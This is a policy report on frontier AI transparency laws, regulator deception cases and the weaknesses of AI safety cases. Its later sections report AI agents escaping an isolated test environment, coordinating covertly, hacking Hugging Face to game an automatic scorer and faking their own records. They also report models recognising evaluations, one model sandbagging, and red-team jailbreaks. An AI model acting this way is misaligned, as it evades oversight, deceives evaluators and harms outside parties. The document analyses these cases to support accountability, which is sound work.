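Medtronic paid for the project, but Yale chose the reviewers. If Medtronic had chosen them, the reviewers would have had the same reason to please the company as the auditors in Gujarat had to please the factories that hired them.

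## What must frontier AI developers tell regulators, and who has been accused of misleading them?

As of early December 2026, no general US law requires a developer to get a permit before releasing a frontier model. An AI developer may publish its safety report on the day the model goes on sale, whereas a medical device maker has to wait for the FDA to review its file before selling the device. Proposals in both houses of Congress would let the government stop a dangerous model, but neither has become law.

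The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require developers to disclose a good deal, as will laws in New York and Illinois that take effect on January 1, 2027. The state laws largely let a developer write its own safety rules, which it must publish and follow.

### Four laws compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision,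 or escapes control.

New York's RAISE Act now uses nearly the same wording. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text appears in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July, and it is very similar to the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

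The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, has this risk.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
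| Developer must publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same as California | Account of its safety practices | Summary of training data |
| Developer must file | Serious incidents within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Serious incidents within 72 hours; the same summaries; a statement of ownership | Serious incidents | Notice of a systemic-risk model; serious incidents; technical documents on request |
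| Who verifies | No required audit | No required audit | Independent auditor, every year | The Commission's AI Office, which can test models |
| False statements | No "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, about following the framework | Same as California | Probably similar, given the shared template | No "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in answer to the Commission |
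| Good-faith defence | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | Same as California | Probably similar | None, but the Commission must find intent or negligence |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff; anonymous internal channel | Nothing in the act; general labour law applies | Protection and confidential channels | EU whistleblower directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

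California's false-statement rule is easier to break than the main rule against securities fraud, because the attorney general doesn't have to prove intent or recklessness. The defence covers only a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose an analyst copies a test result from the wrong column, nobody checks it, and the published report understates how often a model helps with weapons. A court could find the statement unreasonable even though the analyst acted in good faith.

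Under SB 53, this rule covers blog posts and interviews as well as official documents. The EU rule on misleading information applies to what a developer tells the Commission when asked. The Commission could fine a developer for a false statement to the public only if the statement broke some other duty.

The two state laws forbid every frontier developer to make false statements about catastrophic risk, but their penalty clauses apply only to large ones. A start-up with a very powerful model and $400 million in revenue could break the rule without owing the penalty, though the state might still be able to sue it under general consumer protection law.

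Neither California nor New York requires anyone outside the company to check a developer's report. A large developer has to disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators to assess a new model, but it doesn't have to use any. In Europe, most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that goes further. Signatories send the AI Office a detailed report on each systemic-risk model, normally by the time of release. They generally have to use independent evaluators unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

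Illinois will be the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit checks compliance, so a developer that promises little in its framework can pass easily. The developer also hires the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies only the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. The rule does not let the state office that receives the statement refuse a model because it is dangerous. False information in the statement carries a penalty of $1,000 a day.

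#### Incidents that nobody has to report

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out many events a regulator would want to know about. A developer has to report losing control of a model, or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

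An AI agent that breaks out of a test and hacks another company may fall outside the reporting rule if nobody is physically hurt. New York's definition has the same limits. By contrast, medical device makers must report dangerous malfunctions even when nobody has been hurt, which gives the FDA a chance to act before a patient dies.

#### Are the penalties large enough?

If a developer that lies to regulators has a one-in-three chance of being caught, a $1 million penalty costs it about $333,000 on average. The smallest company that California can fine takes in that much revenue in roughly six hours. New York's legislators originally set the maximum penalty at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

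The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, so at the same chance of detection, the expected fine for a lie would be up to €100 million. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it may impose much less. A developer caught lying may also lose customers, but the British research on fines found that markets react far less when the victims are outsiders.

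### Whistleblowers at AI developers

A developer's own staff may be the only people who know that it ignored its framework. SB 53 protects employees who report a developer if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk. This covers reports of false public statements about catastrophic risk, which the law prohibits.

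The protection covers employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but the law doesn't mention journalists. An engineer outside the safety team who comes across evidence must rely on California's older whistleblower law, which covers employees in general and protects reports of suspected violations. Two of the most useful sources at Theranos were junior laboratory workers, and their equivalents at an AI developer might not count as safety staff.

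Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and inform directors and officers every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. This makes it harder for senior managers to claim later that they weren't told.

An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that their report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same without the report. A court can temporarily stop the retaliation while the case continues and award legal fees.

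SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, however. Most of the named whistleblowers in the study by Dyck and colleagues said they had lost their jobs or duties, and a right to sue is a slow remedy for that. Illinois will add confidential reporting channels and protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The EU directive covers a wider group, including contractors and former workers, and protects some people who go public after official channels have failed.

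### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares it with the state laws. In July they and four colleagues introduced a bill that covers only frontier models, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model. Large developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million, would also have to register with the Commerce Department, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year.

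The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee could not depend on the result. It would have access to records and staff. But the developer would still choose the auditor, as in Illinois.

Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need an independent verification organization (IVO). An IVO is a private body that the government licenses to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. This is harder to judge than whether the developer followed its own rules, because the bill defines adequate measures as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about that.

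Some features of the IVO system should make misleading reports less likely:

- The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes to a finished report before officials saw it.
- The government could order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" the first one, which is a form of back-check.
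- An IVO could lose its licence if models that it had approved turned out to have inadequate protection.

The back-checks in Gujarat were routine, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets officials order a second assessment but does not require regular ones. The Act also lets a developer choose any licensed IVO, and it makes licensed IVOs immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few organizations might take the work without that immunity, but the immunity also removes one reason for them to be careful.

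Penalties would be much higher than under state laws. A developer could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count separately. If a court treated a false statement as a continuing violation while it stayed in a published report, leaving it there for 90 days could cost up to $90 million. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day.

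The bill would also close much of the reporting gap. Any loss of control of a frontier model would count as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured, and the developer would have 72 hours to report it.

But its rule on false statements is weaker than California's. It forbids a developer from "knowingly" making an inaccurate statement or giving a false impression in its report on a model, so it would not cover a careless statement or a false assurance in a blog post. A separate rule punishes material misrepresentations in what the largest developers tell the government after an IVO assessment, even if the developer did not know they were false.

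The bill would displace state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says the bill targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. California could probably no longer use SB 53 against misleading public assurances, although the bill preserves laws that apply to businesses generally. The summary lists no section on whistleblowers. Developers have a fair case for one national rule, since different deadlines in three states create extra paperwork. Congress could set a single rule and still copy California's broader wording on false statements.

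The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). According to a Targeted News Service notice, Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow, so the details above may change. Senate negotiators have a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

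### Voluntary testing

The federal government tests some models by agreement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the predecessor of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agreements allowed its staff to test models before and after release.

Such access can reveal faults that a reader of the company's report would miss. In September 2025, OpenAI said CAISI's testers had found a way to take over a user's session in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer, by combining several weaknesses. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

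CAISI cannot force a developer to take part or hold back a release. A developer that expects bad results could withdraw, which limits what its earlier cooperation shows. Even in voluntary testing, it is a federal crime to knowingly and wilfully mislead a federal agency about a material fact in a matter within its authority, usually punishable by up to five years in prison. A developer that gave CAISI a weaker version of its model and described it as the final one would run a serious risk of prosecution.

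### Cruise and its suspended permits

Robotaxis need permits in California, so Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, is the closest precedent for an AI developer that misled a regulator with power over its product. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had allowed Cruise to run cars without drivers, and the Public Utilities Commission had allowed the company to charge passengers.

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

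Cruise employees met officials the next day. They intended to play a video of the whole event instead of describing it, but a poor internet connection interfered with some of the showings, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate. Cruise also sent a written report that left out the dragging to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator.

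The DMV said it learned from another government agency that the car had moved again. Cruise insisted it had shown the DMV the full video. On October 24, three weeks after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Its two main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country.

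The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive them. Cruise had paid for the investigation, though the report was unflattering in other ways. In November 2024 Cruise went further and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The prosecutors, from the same California office that had charged Endovascular, agreed to defer the case for three years, and Cruise paid a $500,000 fine. It had also agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission.

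These payments total about $2.1 million, a tiny sum compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the business. The suspension hurt Cruise far more, and the DMV did not have to prove intent to impose it. It took effect immediately, more than a year before the criminal case ended. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition. The suspension probably contributed to that decision, because it took Cruise's cars off the road while its rivals kept operating.

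Cruise's report was also easy to disprove because a camera had recorded the crash, more than one agency had heard the company's account, and the report left out a simple fact, that a car had moved 20 feet. Few facts about an AI developer's internal tests are that simple, and there may be no second agency with its own version of events to compare.

### The Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI

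SB 53 lets a developer write its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accuses OpenAI of not following its framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group alleges at least three violations this year.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The published reports on these releases contain none of the tiers.

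OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, an older internal policy, and said the newer document explains how that policy fits with particular regulations. Under the older policy, OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for cyber risk, so it does not appear to have hidden that danger.

This defence works better for some risk categories than for others. If the two documents cover the same cyber risk, a reader of Astra's report still learns that the model is dangerous, and the missing tier seems like a formality. But the Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so readers may have had no substitute for the missing tier in that category.

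SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework and to publish summaries of the assessments made under that framework, including the results. OpenAI could therefore have broken the law by not assigning the tiers, or by assigning them and not publishing them. Only its internal records would show which of these happened, if either did. If each release counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

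The accusation remains unproved, and none of this shows that OpenAI lied. But SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about compliance with a framework. If a court found that OpenAI had broken its promise, it might have to ask whether the company had reasonable grounds to say it was confident. The Midas Project compared the promise with the reports, and anyone could repeat the comparison because both were public. That would not have been possible if the law had allowed OpenAI to keep its framework secret.

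### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, and METR, an independent evaluator, later investigated it.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and the company says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

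The complaint also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards out of its experimental models. There can be a good reason to do this, because testers may need to remove safeguards that make a model refuse in order to measure its full ability. The stronger part of the accusation concerns the test's containment. A developer that removes safeguards relies more on containment and monitoring, so it matters more whether its statements about them were true.

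Bonta also accuses OpenAI of resisting his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. He says it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It is hard to judge from the count alone how serious the incidents were. Some could be trivial, and another company might not have counted them. The attorney general would need the incident records to assess their seriousness, just as the FDA's inspector at Endovascular needed the complaint files rather than the company's list.

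OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports, and that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A judge should be able to settle the disagreement about cooperation fairly easily by comparing the subpoenas with what OpenAI handed over.

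No court has ruled on any of these claims. The escape alone does not show that OpenAI's earlier assurances were dishonest. Monitoring logs would help to separate an honest mistake from a misleading claim by showing whether staff watched the tests as closely as the company had said. Internal messages from before July would also help, by showing whether anyone had warned that the environment was unsafe and who had read the warning.

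#### Why the state used older laws

The state brought the case under two general laws rather than directly under SB 53. The first, California's Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200), forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A company can violate it by making a statement that is likely to deceive the public, even if it did not intend to deceive anyone. The second law lets public officials sue to end a public nuisance, which is something that interferes with the rights or safety of a whole community.

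The unfair competition law has some advantages for the state. It covers statements about ordinary security as well as catastrophic risk, so Bonta doesn't have to show that the July incident could have killed 50 people or destroyed $1 billion in property. The civil penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, but courts can count violations by the number of people a statement reached or misled. The maximum penalty for 400 violations would equal the maximum for one breach of SB 53.

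Nuisance law lets a court order a company to remove a danger. Ten Californian cities and counties used it against former makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019 after almost two decades in court. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits he says it made from them. It is uncertain whether a court will treat AI testing as a public nuisance. Lead paint stays on the walls of old houses until workers remove it, but a developer may have changed its testing methods several times before the case reaches trial.

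If the FRONTIER Act passed in its July form, a suit like this could probably still go ahead, because the bill preserves generally applicable laws. But OpenAI might argue that the state was using an old law to impose duties that Congress had reserved for the federal government.

Other states have sued OpenAI, including Florida in June 2026. Boone reports that by November at least eight states had cases against the company, alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults with dangerous medical advice. Those cases are mostly about what the chatbot tells its users, and California's is the one about what OpenAI said about its own tests.

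### What a share listing changes

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has also gone public. If either company made a materially false safety claim in its prospectus, investors can sue under Section 11 without proving intent.

Investors' claims over a false prospectus can be far larger than SB 53's penalties. Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of shares and falsely states in its prospectus that outside experts test every model before release. If the shares fall to 10% below the offering price when the truth comes out, investors who bought in the offering could together claim up to $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum penalty for one violation. The developer could reduce that amount by proving that part of the fall had another cause.

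A prospectus usually contains more warnings than promises, and a warning can mislead investors if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook told investors that its reputation could suffer if outsiders misused its users' data, when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that shareholders could sue over that warning. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. By the same reasoning, shareholders might be able to sue an AI developer that warned that its agents "could" escape from a test when they already had.

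A stock market listing also gives more people a reason to check a developer's claims. Short sellers can bet against the shares, which they can't easily do with a private company. SB 53 offers safety staff no money for reporting a false claim about risk, but the SEC could pay them a reward if the same claim misled investors. Public filings also give employees a fixed text to compare with what they know.

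However, someone harmed by a model who owns no shares cannot sue under these investor protection rules, and a false safety claim that never affects the share price may bring no damages. The rules probably offer the least protection at SpaceX, where investors are also buying into a rocket and satellite business. A lie about the safety of one AI model could matter to a safety regulator but concern too small a part of SpaceX's business for a court to call it material.

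## Where can an AI safety case mislead, and what can an outsider check?

Unlike a one-sentence public assurance, a safety case requires a developer to give its reasons for saying its model is safe, and an outsider can test each reason.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is good at programming, and officials worry that criminals will use it to break into hospital networks. The claim in the developer's safety case is that releasing the model will not lead to a serious attack on a hospital. The evidence is a test in which the model attacked a copy of a hospital network 100 times and failed every time. The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is that if the model cannot take over the copy, it will not help a criminal take over a real network.

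That argument holds only if the copy resembles real hospital networks, the testers made a serious attempt, and the developer releases the same model it tested. If any of these conditions isn't met, the claim can be false even if the test report is accurate.

### Too weak, well guarded or well behaved

The hypothetical developer argues that its model is too weak to do the harm. The developer of a stronger model has to argue instead that safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, will prevent the harm. OpenAI reached this point with GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, the model can find unknown security flaws and, with the right tools and access, exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards.

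A developer may also argue that its model will not try to do harm even when it could. This argument matters especially for models that the company's own staff use, because staff may give them wide access to internal systems. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The report covered nine routes to such an outcome, according to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) recounts that Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible.

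Developers usually combine these arguments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes isolated environments during research, close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release. Some of its claims would be easy to check. OpenAI says that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, so an assessor could order a halt and time it. Its claim that frontier training now runs without live internet access is harder to confirm, because a tester has to look for routes that nobody planned. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July found one another through a tool that OpenAI had given them for installing software.

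In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI admits that its safety cases are still immature. It calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

### A hundred failures in a row

The hypothetical developer reports that its model failed in all 100 attacks on the copied network. If the model's true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.95%. The developer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, only that the model succeeds less than about 3% of the time.

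A criminal who made 100 attempts at a 3% success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate may well be zero, but 100 trials are too few to tell a harmless model from one that would let a persistent criminal succeed.

As a rule of thumb, if the model never succeeds, the upper limit on its success rate is three divided by the number of trials. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 trials without a success. The trials also have to differ. If the testers gave the model the same poor instructions every time, it might fail 3,000 times for the same reason, and a criminal with better instructions might succeed on the first try.

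An outsider can calculate this limit in a minute if the developer publishes the number of trials. To find out whether the true rate is lower, somebody has to run the test many more times, which can be expensive when each attempt takes hours.

### The best of five tests

Suppose a developer tests a dangerous model in five set-ups, each with its own network, tools and instructions, and the model has a 30% chance of passing in any one of them. The chance that it fails all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so it has about an 83% chance of passing at least one.

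Every number in a safety case can be true even if the developer includes only the set-up the model passed. The numbers in the report of 100 failures can also be true despite this kind of selective reporting.

The 83% figure assumes that the set-ups are independent. If they were nearly identical, the model would tend to pass or fail them together, and the chance of at least one pass would fall towards 30%. Selection can happen without any intent to cheat. A team that gets an alarming result may look for a bug in the test, fix something and run it again. If the team doesn't scrutinise reassuring results as closely, it will end up with too many of them.

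The same five tests are strong evidence if the developer has to report every test it runs. An unsafe model would pass all five with a probability of only 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. An outsider therefore needs a complete list of the tests that the developer started, as in a clinical trial registry. Records of computing use can help show whether the list is complete, because a test deleted from the list still used processors. In interviews, engineers can explain why the team dropped a test, which a log may not show.

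### How hard did the testers try?

A model may fail a test because the testers didn't elicit its full abilities. METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected higher scores with more elicitation effort. It also concluded that testing a model's abilities before release is not enough by itself to manage the risk. OpenAI rejected the suggestion that it was compromising on safety.

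An outsider can check for weak elicitation by rerunning the test with better tools and more time. If another week's work raises the score sharply, the first result was well below the model's limit. The developer's records also show how long its testers worked and what they gave the model. A regulator could compare this with the effort the company put into the scores it advertises to customers. However, even extensive testing can't rule out that a criminal will find a better approach.

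Claims about safeguards can also mislead, because a filter that stops a casual user may not stop an expert. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of forbidden request, for every system it had tested. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find one for one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. In the United States, CAISI's testers found a flaw that let them take over sessions in ChatGPT Agent. A developer can honestly say that its safeguards have improved, but a good safety case would also state how long they withstood attack and how skilled the attackers were.

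### Was it the same model?

Outside testers often receive a model before the developer has finished it. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent groups evaluate early checkpoints, which are versions saved during a model's development, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Developers have a good reason to do this, because waiting for the final version would delay the release or leave testers even less time. But after the tests, the developer may train the model further or release it with different tools and filters, which could make it safer or more dangerous than the version tested.

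A digital fingerprint could show whether the files match. This is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a model's weights, and in practice any change to the weights produces a different string. The tester would record the fingerprint at the start and compare it with the final version's. A match would not rule out changes to the filters, so the tester would also need a description of the rest of the product.

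A tester without access to the weights can ask both versions the same questions and compare the answers. This would probably catch a major change but could miss a small one that affects only rare, dangerous requests.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a device maker's monitor in a clinical trial, a language model can often tell that it is being tested. *A Science of Scheming* lists results from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and sabotage. In Apollo's tests, a near-final version of Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples. Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

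Astra's written statements that it was being tested cannot explain the whole improvement. If it had behaved well whenever it mentioned a test and otherwise as badly as GPT-5.6 Sol, it would still have falsified labels in roughly 18% to 21% of runs, assuming those recognition rates applied to the labelling task. Either Astra does behave better, or it often recognised the test without writing this down. Apollo could not tell which from the model's written reasoning.

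A model's written step-by-step reasoning, or chain-of-thought, may also be written partly for the people reading it. In October 2026, when Apollo asked Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon whether it was in an evaluation, the model greeted the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Argon misbehaved significantly less than its predecessors, but it also mentioned tests significantly more often, which made Apollo less confident in the improvement.

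A claim that a model can't do something may also be less reliable if the model can tell when it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo found evidence that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had deliberately done worse than it could.

Hidden tests can help if testers build them from ordinary work and keep them away from the developer. Theranos defeated a similar check by choosing which machine ran the test samples, so testers need to know that the AI model they are testing is the one on sale.

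Records of what a model did when nobody was testing its honesty may be more informative. Staff who use a model every day generate thousands of these records, but outsiders rarely see them. OpenAI's agents left many in July, when they attacked Hugging Face instead of solving the security exercises they were supposed to solve.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined those records at OpenAI's offices. They had planned a two-day visit at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents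 joined the attack.

Many of the agents had received exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also believed the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI had not set up that check.

Some agents learned to falsify parts of their own records. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR studied contained a command or result that an agent had faked. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. Still, they point to a risk that a test subject will alter its own records, which the FDA did not face with Mid-Link's guinea pigs. An auditor who asks an AI developer for its full records may also need to know whether the model could have changed them.

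METR also tested whether its records were complete. OpenAI first chose about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. METR then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. The FDA inspector at Endovascular had no second record, like the message board, to compare with the company's list of 55 complaints.

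The investigation had serious limits, most of which METR itself disclosed. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded whether its safeguards worked, how well it had investigated the incident and whether its planned fixes were adequate. METR interviewed nine researchers but could not search OpenAI's systems directly. It also couldn't question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut that model off. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted the removal.

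The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so METR had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The same model had supplied the other 5% of the attackers. METR caught several errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it.

METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced its drafting and editing, but it stood by its conclusions.

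OpenAI and METR published separate reports on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims. METR's findings are good evidence of what the agents did, but they can't settle California's accusation that OpenAI overstated how closely it monitored its models.

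### The public report and the private one

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments before and after publication. For the 2025 pilot report, it read both the full text and the public version. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR judged the company's redactions by their scope and justification, whether they were fairly balanced against the public's interest, and whether they hid anything material.

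A reviewer who sees the full argument can find gaps in it as well as wrong figures. In early 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on AI that automates AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised the report's use of a survey, because earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

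The next report, in August 2026, shows why the private version matters. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had substantially sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding a factor of two seemed "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

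The public sentence was literally true of that indicator, but someone who read only "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily imagine a factor of 1.3. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already.

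METR read the private version during a longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

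Readers cannot check most of this for themselves. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a serious concern if faster progress is the danger. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so the public knows where it has to trust METR's judgement.

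Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal body, can also ask for an outside review. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) noted that the trust had not requested one for the August report and recommended that it do so next time. A reviewer the trust appointed would be less beholden to the company's managers.

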